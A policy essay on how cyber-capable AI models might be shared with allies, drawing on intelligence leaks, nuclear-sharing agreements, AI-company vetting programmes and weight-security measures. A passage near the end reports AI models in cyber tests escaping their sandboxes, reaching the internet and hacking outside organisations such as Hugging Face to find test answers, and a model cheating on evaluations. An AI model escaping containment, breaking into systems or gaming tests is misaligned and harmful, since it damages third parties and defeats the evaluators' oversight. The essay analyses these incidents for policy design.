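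Jack Teixeira, a junior computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret reports in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. They covered the war in Ukraine and American intelligence on allies, including South Korea and Israel. He had received a top-secret clearance although his school had suspended him over remarks about weapons. Supervisors later caught him looking at intelligence he did not need for his work, but some failed to report everything they knew. The Air Force disciplined 15 people and temporarily took the intelligence mission away from his unit. Teixeira received a 15-year sentence in 2024.

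The main problem in these cases arose after hiring, so more interviews beforehand would not have solved it. Delisle, Snowden and Teixeira could all copy large amounts of material after passing their checks, and Teixeira's supervisors had seen warning signs.

### The Shadow Brokers and WannaCry

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools it had obtained from the NSA. The release is the closest precedent for a leaked cyber-capable model, because anyone who downloaded the tools could use them to attack computers.

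The most damaging was EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later. On 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted victims' files so the attackers could demand payment to unlock them. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's health service trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

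Nobody has publicly established how the tools left the NSA, so it is unclear whether vetting failed or someone broke into a computer. In November 2017 the White House published the rules agencies use to decide whether to report a flaw or keep it secret. Publishing them may have made some decisions easier to question, but it did not directly address how agencies guard their tools.

Pakistan needed years to turn stolen centrifuge designs into a working programme, whereas the WannaCry attack came four weeks after the release of EternalBlue. The attack also hit allies that had never seen the tool. Refusing to share a cyber capability with a country protects neither that country nor the supplier if the capability leaks from the supplier.

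### How many leaks came from the senior partner

Three of these six leaks came from the United States, the senior partner in most Western intelligence sharing. The others came from Britain's team, a Dutch contractor and Canada. The United States was the source of three of the four leaks since 2000.

This list is evidence against the assumption that danger comes mainly from adding foreigners. A ban on foreigners would have kept Fuchs out of Los Alamos, but it would not have stopped Snowden or Teixeira. Junior partners therefore have good reason to ask for inspections in both directions, as in 1952, since their own secrets can leak in Washington. The list does not show that Americans are worse at keeping secrets, because the United States has far more secrets than its allies, and about four million people held American clearances in the late 2010s. It also includes only famous cases, and governments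 may have kept others quiet.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI vet users

AI companies began vetting users while defenders were demanding quick access, a pressure much like the one wartime governments faced. As of April 2026, Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to just over 40 organisations without publishing detailed criteria. *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald, quotes the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati, who objected that such criteria were "opaque and unappealable".

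Anthropic has since published much more. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the requirements for its three access tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
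| Applicants | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main security controls | Login with a second factor; access keys replaced weekly | Also phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, background checks | Also single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; reviewed with the US government |

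Anthropic checks an individual's identity with a government photo ID and may also require a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number and, for the higher tiers, proof of relevant work, such as testers' professional certificates. Anthropic can enforce some of the security controls through its own software, but it relies on the organisation's word for others, including the background checks. The published rules do not mention inspection visits.

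Anthropic also considers the applicant's state, though less openly. An October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed an applicant's legal environment among the possible grounds for refusal, along with the risk that someone could divert the model's capabilities or compel access to them. The company was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It named no countries and no laws that would decide an application, so a government wanting to follow Japan's example would not know what to change. Existing Project Glasswing members needed no new review for current models.

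OpenAI's programme, now named Daybreak, has its own tiers and puts more emphasis on protecting the account. OpenAI checks individual applicants' government ID and signals such as the health of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Applicants must then use a physical security key, which is much harder to steal through a fake login page than a password. IT Brief New Zealand reported that OpenAI was also tightening restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions.

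In August 2026 OpenAI acknowledged a technical error in its verification process and revoked access for the affected individual accounts. It invited some users to apply again, although its ordinary verification process allowed no retries or appeals. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

An identity check would have stopped none of the known leakers described above, because they all worked under their real names. The companies can watch how people use a hosted model and close an account, whereas the NSA had no such control over the files Snowden stole. Anthropic requires most members of its programme to let it keep their data for this purpose, but it honours existing exemptions. The exempt organisations may be the ones with the most sensitive systems, which would give them a good reason to want the exemption, but it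 leaves Anthropic with less evidence if someone misuses their account.

### The unauthorised users of April 2026

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview without authorization since the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems.

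One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. There were also no reports that it had copied the weights, so this was a failure to control use of the model rather than the loss of the model itself.

As with Khan, the weak point was a contractor. No allied government was involved, and at the time Britain was the only other country with access. David Lindner, a security chief quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". He also assumed that China had gained access, but offered no evidence beyond the group's success.

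### The odds of a leak as the circle grows

Lindner's intuition can be put as a formula. Suppose each person with access has a chance p of causing a leak in any one year. The chance that a given person does not leak that year is 1 − p. If people act independently, the chance that none of n people leaks over t years is 1 − p multiplied by itself nt times. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

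P = 1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

With p = 0.00001 (one in 100,000), this gives about 1% for 1,000 people over one year, 10% for 10,000 and 63% for 100,000. This p is only illustrative, because nobody has measured the rate for users of AI models.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated p from three secrets that insiders exposed. The lowest estimate, about 0.000004, came from the NSA surveillance that Snowden revealed, and the highest, about 0.000245, from faulty forensic work at the FBI. Putting both into the formula shows how much depends on p:

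| People with access for one year | p = 0.000004 | p = 0.00001 | p = 0.000245 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 1% | 22% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 10% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 33% | 63% | Over 99% |

Grimes intended the estimates to be low. For the NSA, he counted all 30,000 staff, although far fewer would have known about the programme. He also assumed that each secret had a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. However, he studied only secrets that came out, which could push the estimates up. All three secrets involved conduct that an insider might want to expose on principle, and a bank's security team has less reason to leak its access to Mythos.

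Grimes's own formula gives 47% rather than 63% for 100,000 people at p = 0.00001, because it uses the chance of at least one leak in a year as the yearly rate of leaks. The two formulas nearly agree for small groups. A published correction (Grimes 2016, *Correction*) changes the calculation only when the number of people varies over time.

Anthropic's user limits matter because the chance of a leak rises with n. If 200 organisations each had 25 users, 5,000 people would have access. At p = 0.00001, the chance of a leak would be about 5% a year; across Grimes's range for p, it would be between 2% and 71%. Defense Access has no default limit, so it could easily add more people than both higher tiers combined.

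### Why people do not leak independently

The formula assumes that each person leaks independently, with the same odds every year. Grimes's *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* makes this assumption explicit, describing the process as memoryless. Real leaks don't fit this assumption, because one cause can affect many people. A poor background-check company may pass many unsuitable people, and an unpopular policy can anger a whole office. A thief who breaks into a shared login system may get every account on it.

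For a given average p, shared causes like these usually make at least one leak less likely than the formula gives, because leaks bunch together. In an extreme case, 10,000 people might all depend on one system with a 1% chance of a break-in each year. If that were the only danger, the chance of a leak would be 1% a year however many people used the system, but a single break-in could expose all 10,000 accounts.

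Users also differ in how much they can access. As an administrator, Snowden could reach far more files than an ordinary analyst, so adding one administrator may increase the risk more than adding a hundred readers. The formula is useful for showing that risk grows with the number of users, but a supplier should count shared systems and powerful accounts separately.

### A rule for admitting one more partner

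Suppose a new partner would give access to m people, each with a yearly leak chance of q. Over t years, the chance that at least one of them leaks is 1 − (1 − q)^(mt), which is roughly mqt when the result is small. Let s be the chance, over the same period, that an outsider breaks into the partner's shared systems or its government seizes the account. If L is the harm from a leak and B is the harm that the partner's defenders would prevent, the supplier should admit the partner when:

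B > L × (mqt + s)

B should include attacks prevented in other countries, since a flaw found by one ally can lead to a patch for everyone. L is much smaller if the partner has a login that the provider can close than if it has a copy of the weights.

For a partner with 500 users, a q of 0.00001 and a 1% chance of a break-in or seizure over one year, the added risk of a leak is about 1.5%, so the partner should prevent at least 1.5% as much harm as a leak would cause. Cutting the number of users to 50 would lower the risk to 1.05%. Better system security that halved the chance of a break-in or seizure would lower it slightly further, to 1%, and would leave far more people able to fix flaws.

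The rule counts the full added risk of admitting a partner even if the model has probably leaked already, because a second leak may reach a more dangerous attacker than the first. One objection is that this overstates the risk, since the secret would already be lost. Taken literally, that objection would make it reasonable to admit almost anyone once security was bad enough.

The supplier should apply the same test to domestic organizations, and to any contractor that can reach the model. If both have equally good security, an allied emergency team with 50 users adds less risk than an American company with 5,000.

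## What is handed over: the model, the use of it, or its results

The risk that an approved partner adds depends heavily on what the supplier gives it. Sharing can take five main forms, listed here from the most given away to the least:

1. A copy of the weights, which the ally runs on its own machines.
2. A sealed copy, which runs in the ally's country inside a facility that the supplier keeps locked.
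3. Hosted access, in which the ally sends requests to machines the provider controls.
4. A supplier's team, which uses the model on the ally's behalf.
5. Findings alone, such as a description of a flaw or a patch for it.

As far as the public record shows, allied governments could use the restricted models of 2026 only through hosted access. Military allies have tried arrangements similar to each of the five forms, mostly with nuclear weapons.

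### Weapon designs under the Mutual Defence Agreement

The nearest precedent for handing over a model's weights is the US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958, which covers the design of nuclear weapons. The U.S. Department of Energy's fact sheet *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) describes it as the most comprehensive agreement of its kind the United States has with any country. Britain had just tested a hydrogen bomb and was the only ally to meet the "substantial progress" requirement.

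The two governments revised the text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2024). They exchange information for defence planning, training, delivery systems and military reactors when both agree it is necessary. If information would help the recipient design or build weapons, the government that holds it decides, after consultation, whether the recipient needs it. Even in this partnership, the supplier releases design secrets piece by piece. It could not release model weights that way, because a working copy contains everything the model can do.

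The agreement also covers material. Between 1960 and 1979 Britain sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium in exchange for about 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases a warhead's power. *Briefing on US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (2024), from the local anti-nuclear group Salisbury CND, cites a count of 955 non-nuclear weapon parts sent from the United States to Britain between 2020 and 2023. Neither country may send the other a complete weapon.

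At a House of Lords hearing, published as the International Agreements Committee's *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024), Joe Pitt-Rashid of the Ministry of Defence accepted that Britain gets more from the agreement than it gives, but could not put a figure on the savings. He thought the main benefit to the Americans was having a second group of scientists who could challenge their work. An ally with its own copy of a model could offer something similar, because its researchers could test the model in ways the maker had not tried.

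Until 2024, the provisions on transferring material and parts had an end date, which the governments had to keep extending. The amendment removed that date. It took effect on 14 November 2024 and made the whole agreement enduring, according to the Ministry of Defence's *USA* (2025), a written answer to Parliament. Pitt-Rashid at first called such changes "housekeeping", but withdrew the word after peers pointed out that Parliament would lose its regular chance to examine the agreement.

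Either country can end the agreement but can't take back what the other has learned. The rules on secrecy and on passing information to third countries still apply after the agreement ends, and the two governments must settle disagreements by consultation, without a court or arbitrator. An ally that kept a copy of a model after a quarrel would likewise be bound only by its promise.

Two less prominent clauses would suit an agreement to share a model. If Britain invents something using American information, it generally has to give the United States the American rights to the invention, but keeps a free licence for government and defence use. A supplier of weights could ask for similar rights to any improvements an ally makes. Under the second clause, the recipient gives up most claims against the supplier for harm caused by using what it received.

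### Trident missiles from a shared stock

Britain's submarine missiles show how an ally can control a weapon but still depend on its supplier. In December 1962, President Kennedy met Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, in Nassau and agreed to sell Britain Polaris missiles. The two countries signed the Polaris Sales Agreement the following April and later extended it to Trident, the missile Britain uses today. According to *Polaris Sales Agreement*, by the US Navy's Strategic Systems Programs, Britain promised to use its Polaris submarines for the defence of the Western alliance, except where it decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake. Britain builds the warheads and the submarines itself.

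Britain's prime minister can order a Trident launch without American involvement. The UK Defence Journal's *Britain has full operational control over Trident* quotes an official reply that the United States cannot veto or prevent British use. But Chatham House's *The UK's nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025) explains that the missiles go back to America for maintenance every few years. Britain also buys the protective shells for its warheads in America.

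People disagree about whether Britain owns its Trident missiles. Dombey writes in *Britain's Nuclear Subservience* that Britain rents them. The Ministry of Defence's *Trident Missiles* (2026) says Britain buys title to an agreed number from a shared stock at Kings Bay, Georgia. The ministry's account is more legally precise, but owning a number of missiles in an American depot gives Britain less independence than "title" suggests. A Guardian article archived by News Sniffer quotes a 2014 commission on Trident, which estimated that without American cooperation the British force would probably last months rather than years.

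Weights don't need maintenance, but an ally with a copy would still depend on the maker for new versions. An ally that received Mythos Preview in April 2026 and nothing afterwards would have been three versions behind by November. It could still find flaws, but attackers with newer models could find flaws that it missed.

Britain takes a standard Trident missile and adds its own warhead, the most secret part. An ally could similarly take a standard AI model and build its own software around it to select targets for testing, supply confidential code and check the results. The supplier would never need to see that software.

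### American bombs on allied bases

Under NATO nuclear sharing, which began in the 1950s, the United States keeps nuclear weapons in allied countries for allied forces to deliver in a war. The allies supply the aircraft, and in the early years they also operated missiles. American law required the weapons to stay in American custody until a war began.

In November and December 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected 15 nuclear weapon sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. According to a State Department summary published by the National Security Archive, they considered American custody of the weapons "fictional". Some bombs were loaded on allied aircraft that had to be ready to take off within minutes. Harold Agnew, a physicist who advised the committee, later recalled one young American soldier with a rifle guarding several of these aircraft.

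At a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), its chairman, Chet Holifield, said that the United States had in practice turned the weapons over to friendly nations and kept only "a token custody". He worried about spying, sabotage and a "Colonel's Revolt", in which officers seized the weapons from their own government. He also pointed out that the Atomic Energy Act referred to transfer and possession, never to custody. The executive branch had used the word "custody" to meet a legal requirement while keeping very little physical control.

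Agnew proposed an electronic lock, later known as a permissive action link, with a code that Americans would hold. In 1962 the administration resumed sending weapons to allied units on the condition that the locks received top priority, according to a White House briefing record from the National Security Archive. Kennedy ordered the locks on 6 June for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether held for American or allied forces, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

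The memorandum includes advice from Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser. Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electro-mechanical lock that needed a preset number. For bombs that were hard to convert, a combination lock would cover the socket for an arming plug, which the bomb needed to go off. The plugs for those bombs and for short-range weapons would stay in safes that could destroy their contents. There was no solution yet for the Davy Crockett, a weapon so small that troops might carry it close to the front.

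Wiesner listed four things a lock might do: stop a deranged individual, satisfy the legal requirement for American control, prevent soldiers from using a weapon without orders in a crisis, and make a weapon useless to a group or country that seized it. He thought the available locks would help a lot against individuals and unauthorised soldiers. They could not fully protect a seized weapon unless the weapon also destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

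Military commanders worried about the opposite failure. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the committee that a nuclear war might destroy the headquarters holding the codes or cut its communications, leaving American troops with weapons they could not use. Committee members had already found one base that relied on commercial telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris. Wiesner answered that officers could release the code to the American custodian in the field if necessary, which would give up the extra control.

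### A sealed copy and the security of its weights

A supplier could place a copy of a model in an allied data centre on terms similar to those for the submarine reactor that Britain will build for Australia under AUKUS, the most recent nuclear precedent. Commodore Paul Carter told the International Agreements Committee that Australia would receive a complete power module and have no access to the fuel inside. Australian crews would operate it and could call on British and American experts.

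Preventing weights from being copied is harder, because the computer has to read them whenever it runs the model. A thief could copy them from storage, a backup or the computer's memory, or recruit an insider. The main protection is encryption. Some chips can keep data encrypted and receive the key only after checking that they are running approved software. The supplier would also need to limit the number of administrators, require two people for sensitive changes and inspect the hardware for tampering.

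Another protection is to limit how fast data can leave the building. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A thief could send that over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. At one megabit per second, the theft would take about 93 days, but the connection could still carry around 30,000 tokens of answers each second. A speed limit therefore gives guards time to notice a theft over the network, but it doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

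RAND, an American research institute, proposed five levels of security for model weights in 2024, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. A sealed copy in an allied capital would be a target for such states, and every extra site adds guards, contractors and machines to check.

The supplier would control the copy through a key that expires. If the key lasted 30 days, the ally could keep using the model for up to 30 days after losing contact, but anyone who seized the building might be able to use it for just as long. A one-day key would reduce that risk but recreate Lemnitzer's problem, because an attack on the ally's communications could disable the model when the ally needed it most.

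A sealed model is easier to protect than a bomb in one respect. Wiesner's self-destruct mechanism would have destroyed a US weapon, but a supplier that erases a sealed copy of a model still has the original. The equipment could therefore delete the weights at the first sign of tampering, and after a false alarm they would only need to be reinstalled.

The host would want some control too. British and American officers each held a key to the Thor nuclear missiles based in England from the late 1950s, so neither country could launch one alone. The host of a sealed model could similarly insist on approving any software update or new use, while the supplier kept the key to the weights.

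### The Multilateral Force and the Nuclear Planning Group

Locks gave Washington firmer control but did not give allies more influence over nuclear policy. The committee's study after the 1960 visits listed six possible arrangements, from complete American possession to giving weapons to individual countries. One was to transfer the weapons to an independent NATO force.

American officials developed a version of this idea as the Multilateral Force. Under the main proposal, 25 surface ships would carry 200 Polaris missiles, and each ship would have a crew from several countries. The United States would keep a veto over firing them. West Germany was the most interested, France was opposed and Britain was reluctant. The veto was the basic difficulty, because allies would be paying for missiles they could not use without American consent, but removing it would allow more governments to start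 a nuclear war. President Johnson stopped pressing for the force at the end of 1964.

NATO set up the Nuclear Planning Group two years later. Allied defence ministers used it to discuss American plans and agree guidelines on when NATO might use nuclear weapons. The group gave them information and influence without any new hardware, though American bombs stayed on allied bases under the older arrangement.

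A similar group for cyber-capable models could show allied officials test results before a release and let them comment on access rules. That would have helped in the autumn of 2026, when allied governments could not read the August framework. But membership would not give an ally the means to find flaws in a water company's network, so it would also need one of the five forms of sharing.

At the 1962 hearing, Holifield objected to White House advisers who wanted to treat all NATO members alike. He thought that selling a submarine to Britain should not oblige the United States to sell one to Italy. Lemnitzer agreed that each ally should get what suited its role, but expected diplomatic pressure for equal treatment. A supplier of models will face the same pressure if one ally gets a sealed copy and another gets only a login.

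### Hosted access

With hosted access, the ally chooses what to work on and can start immediately. It can also get each new version without installing anything, if its permission covers that version. The provider can monitor queries, which makes misuse easier to detect, but the ally may have to send its secret code to a foreign company.

Ukraine has lived with a similar dependence since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. *Ukraine's Cyber Defence Evolution* (2026), published by NATO CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, surveyed and interviewed 39 people at 21 Ukrainian organisations. More than 85% of the organisations relied heavily on American suppliers. The brief describes foreign technology companies as vital to Ukraine's survival, but also as a dependency that might limit its freedom to make decisions. The sample is small, but it includes people who had to keep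 networks running during a war, and their experience suggests that dependence can be worth accepting when the alternative is weaker defence.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, are more worried. They point out that Europe's strongest cyber tools come from a private company, under a licence that a foreign government grants and can withdraw. The June cut-off supports their concern, because neither a contract with the company nor good conduct by the ally would have kept Mythos 5 available.

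NATO was among the organisations that gained access to Anthropic's model in June, shortly before the cut-off, according to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey. It later gained access to OpenAI's. Tucker (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help in a November exercise. The exercise combined hosted access with help from the supplier's team, which makes sense for an organisation that has the authority to use a model but little experience with it.

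### Lending the effect and keeping the tool

NATO allies already share some cyber capabilities without handing them over, under an arrangement called Sovereign Cyber Effects Provided Voluntarily by Allies (SCEPVA). A NATO commander asks for an effect, such as disrupting an enemy's communications, and a member country decides whether to help. If it agrees, its own staff plan and carry out the operation with its own tools, and the commander gets the result.

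NATO does not conduct offensive cyber operations as an alliance. In Breaking Defense (2018), Major General Wolfgang Renner, who led its new cyber operations centre, said NATO would instead integrate cyber effects from allies "who are willing to volunteer". Those allies keep command of their own operations. According to C4ISRNET (2019), David Bailey, a lawyer for US Army Cyber Command, told a conference that this posed a challenge because the NATO commander would not control the effects.

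Countries guard their cyber weapons because others can learn from them. *Sharing Cyber Capabilities within the Alliance*, from the NATO-accredited air power centre JAPCC, explains that an adversary can copy or reverse-engineer a cyber weapon, and that the weapon stops working once the adversary fixes the flaw it uses. An ally that shares a cyber weapon may therefore lose both its secrecy and the chance to use it.

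Because of this secrecy, a commander may know too little about an operation to judge whether it will work, whether it is lawful or whether it will interfere with another ally's activities. The ally asked to help may also refuse or take too long. C2COE's *Not a Flaw, but by Design* (2026), from NATO's centre of expertise on command and control, defends the arrangement as a realistic response to national control over cyber weapons. That is a fair explanation of why SCEPVA exists, but it is less reassuring to a commander whose plan depends on an ally choosing to help.

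Defensive work is easier to share this way because it happens on the ally's own network. US Cyber Command has sent teams to other countries, at their invitation, to look for intruders on their networks, including in Ukraine shortly before the 2022 invasion. A supplier could send a similar team with a cyber-capable model. The ally could watch the work, decide which systems the team may touch and keep the findings.

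The ally would learn little about how to use the model and would reveal a great deal about its own weaknesses to the team. Organisations would also have to wait their turn. A supplier with 20 teams, each spending two weeks per customer, could help about 500 organisations a year if the teams took almost no breaks. That might cover an alliance's most important ministries and power companies, but it would fall far short of covering its hospitals.

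### Negative guidance to France

The United States shared even less with France, and their public agreement of 1961 left out weapon design. In the 1970s, under President Nixon, American officials began secretly helping the French weapons programme. The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed the arrangement in 1989.

French scientists described their plans, and the Americans indicated whether those plans would work. The practice became known as negative guidance because the Americans were mainly steering the French away from mistakes. It let officials argue that they were not handing over designs, which the law restricted. The French still had to come up with the ideas, but could avoid spending years and nuclear tests on the wrong ones.

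Simple answers can convey a lot. If each yes or no eliminates half of the remaining possibilities, 20 answers can pick out one design from about a million. Most real questions are less efficient. Suppose there are eight equally likely designs and a scientist asks whether one of them works. The expected information, measured in bits, is:

H = −(1/8) log₂(1/8) − (7/8) log₂(7/8) ≈ 0.54

A question that split the eight designs evenly would give a full bit of information. But a "no" that prevents a failed nuclear test may be far more useful than you would expect from its information content, so a supplier should consider how much work each answer saves.

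The equivalent for a cyber-capable model would be a checking service. An ally could submit a suspected flaw or a proposed patch, and the supplier could use the model to check whether the flaw was real or the patch worked. This would suit a country whose researchers are good but have more unconfirmed reports than they can check. A country with few researchers needs the supplier to search for flaws and send it complete findings.

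Findings cannot cover a ministry's private systems unless the ministry sends the supplier its code. The ally also has to trust that the list of flaws is complete, since the supplier's government may be keeping some for spying. A findings service can also leak. One published NSA exploit was enough for the WannaCry attackers, who did not need access to the agency itself.

### Choosing between the five forms

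| Form | What can leak | Who can switch it off | What the ally can do alone | How fast it gets help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights | The whole model, permanently | The ally | Anything its computers can run, including a version without refusals | At once, but new versions depend on the supplier |
| Sealed copy | The whole model, if someone breaks the protection | The supplier, through the key; the ally, by cutting the power | Approved work until the key expires | At once |
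| Hosted access | Logins, answers and any code the ally sends | The provider or its government | Choose tasks within the provider's limits | At once, while the account and connection work |
| Supplier's team | The ally's weaknesses and some of the team's methods | Either side | Very little | Days to months, depending on the queue |
| Findings alone | The flaws in the report | The supplier can stop sending more but cannot recall old ones | Fix what the findings describe | Whenever the supplier finds and sends something |

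Most allied hospitals and small utilities have few people who could use a model, so findings and ready-made patches are the best starting point for them. A national emergency team acting for them should have hosted access so it can respond the same day, and could ask for a supplier's team when a case is too difficult.

A sealed copy makes sense for a few ministries whose code must not leave the country, or as a backup if the hosted service fails. The backup could be an older version, which would be less damaging to lose. Giving an ally the weights outright is hard to justify for defence alone, since a sealed copy can do nearly all the same work. The ally would mainly gain independence from the supplier, which is what the supplier has most reason to withhold.

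### Copies, imitations and models that act alone

All these precedents depend on the supplier being able to tell where its property is. The Americans can count the missiles at Kings Bay and the parts they ship to Britain. Model weights can be copied with almost no effort. An ally could return or delete a model but keep another copy that an inspector might not find, so a promise to return weights gives the supplier much less assurance than a promise to return a missile.

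Even if a supplier never releases the weights, a rival can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each would be about four gigabytes of text. The one-megabit-per-second connection that would take 93 days to carry the stolen weights could carry those answers in about nine hours. The copy would probably be weaker than the original and do best on the kinds of task users had asked about, but those may be the tasks that matter to an attacker. Sharing only the model's findings carries much less of this risk, because they omit most of its working.

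Nuclear agreements have no good equivalent for the transfer of skill from one AI model to another. If material from both countries becomes mixed, the Mutual Defence Agreement lets the recipient pass some of it to another country as long as it keeps an equal amount. Nobody can measure how much of one model's skill has gone into another as they can measure nuclear material.

A model also lasts longer than the cyber weapons that SCEPVA protects. The EternalBlue exploit stopped working on machines once they were patched, but Mythos can look for another flaw after defenders fix one it found.

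The largest difference is that a model can take actions nobody asked for. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models for cyber capability with their safeguards reduced. The models broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. According to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, Anthropic then reviewed its own cyber tests and found three cases in which its models had reached the internet and broken into outside organisations. The test environments should have been sealed, but Anthropic had set them up incorrectly. An earlier warning came in June, when the evaluator METR reported that one of the OpenAI models cheated so often that METR could not measure its abilities reliably.

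A permissive action link keeps a bomb locked until someone with permission enters a code. A similar lock would not have prevented the OpenAI incident, because staff had permission to run the models and the trouble began afterwards. A cyber-capable model therefore needs limits that work throughout a session, such as a network with no route to the internet and an independent system that can stop the run.

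The form of sharing determines who has to provide those limits. With hosted access, the provider does, although an ally that connects the model to its own network has to secure that connection. With a sealed copy, the supplier and host share the job and need to agree in advance who can stop a run without asking the other. An ally with the weights has to do it alone. The two companies that knew these models best failed at it, so an ally asking for weights should first have to show that it can contain the model in a realistic test.

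A supplier might also want to copy the clause by which Britain gives up most claims over American nuclear technology. Such a waiver would be reasonable if an ally ran a model carelessly, but much less so if the model escaped because of behaviour the maker had seen in its own tests and not disclosed. The supplier should therefore have to share its incident reports before the ally accepts the risk.

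## Conditions on use and how they are checked

Allies that receive reactors, missiles or access to AI models usually have to accept conditions on how they use them, and the supplier needs a way to learn of breaches. These conditions can be precise, as in American civil nuclear agreements, but hard to enforce, as American checks on exported arms show.

### What a section 123 agreement requires

American agreements to supply civilian reactors and fuel must meet the requirements of section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a briefing for Congress, sets out the criteria for countries without recognised nuclear weapons. The table lists the main criteria, each with its nearest equivalent for a cyber-capable model.

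| Condition | What the partner accepts | Nearest equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful use | No use in a nuclear explosive or for any other military purpose | No attacks on systems without their owner's permission |
| Safeguards | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the country's nuclear material, and checks on supplied items never lapse | Logs and inspection of sessions |
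| Physical protection | Secure storage and transport | Secure logins and devices |
| Consent to retransfer | US approval before anyone else receives the material | No sharing of accounts or exploits |
| Consent to enrich or reprocess | US approval before steps that could produce bomb material | Approval before turning a flaw into an exploit |
| Consent to storage | US approval for where plutonium and highly enriched uranium are kept | Limits on stocks of unpatched flaws |
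| Right of return | The United States may demand everything back after a nuclear test or the end of IAEA safeguards | Closing the account |

The conditions on a supplied nuclear reactor also apply to any plutonium it makes. A similar rule for AI models would cover the software flaws an ally finds with a model, as well as the account it used to find them.

A government can give consent case by case or in advance. After Japan asked in 1978 to send spent nuclear fuel to Britain for reprocessing, which separates out the plutonium, the United States approved such requests individually for ten years. A revised agreement in 1988 gave Japan 30 years of advance consent for shipments to Europe.

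Before approving a new reprocessing plant, American officials must give most weight to "timely warning", meaning whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the country responsible could make a bomb from the material. For planning purposes, the IAEA estimates that making a bomb from plutonium still in spent fuel would take one to three months. An AI model can turn a software flaw into an exploit overnight, so a monthly inspection could identify who was responsible for an attack but would come too late to stop it.

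### India's 1974 test

These conditions are stricter than the ones India accepted in the 1950s. Canada agreed in 1955 to supply India with a research reactor, CIRUS, which started up in July 1960, according to the Nuclear Museum. The United States supplied heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. India promised Canada that it would use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only", as quoted by Abraham and Ramana. It made a similar promise to the United States about the heavy water.

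On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The United States and the Soviet Union had both experimented with nuclear explosions for digging and other engineering work, so the idea seemed less strange then than it does now.

In 1970 the United States told India that it would not accept any nuclear explosion, whatever its purpose, as a peaceful use of CIRUS plutonium. Indian officials replied that they did not intend to develop weapons but could use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, according to Firstpost. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a State Department cable written on the day of the test, acknowledged that India had never agreed with the American interpretation and found no deception in India's public statements about its plans. The cable also cites a 1972 opinion from Canada's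 nuclear regulator that someone could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass off the loss as scrap or processing waste.

People still disagree about whether India broke its promise. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms-control expert quoted by Dawn, said that India had cheated and now admits it was testing a weapon design. Abraham and Ramana point out that a "peaceful" nuclear explosion is technically no different from any other. India's position was weak after 1970, because it knew how the heavy-water supplier interpreted the promise. But the suppliers had not defined "peaceful", and the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) describes the safeguards on the reactor as lax.

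Congress tightened the Atomic Energy Act in 1978. Section 123 agreements now rule out any nuclear explosive device, even one a partner calls peaceful. Inspectors can look for a device or missing plutonium, but they cannot verify what a partner intends.

### Inspections of exported arms

Countries that receive American arms accept limits on what they use the arms for, whom they pass them to and how they store them. The State Department checks commercial exports through a programme called Blue Lantern, and the Defense Department checks government-to-government transfers through Golden Sentry.

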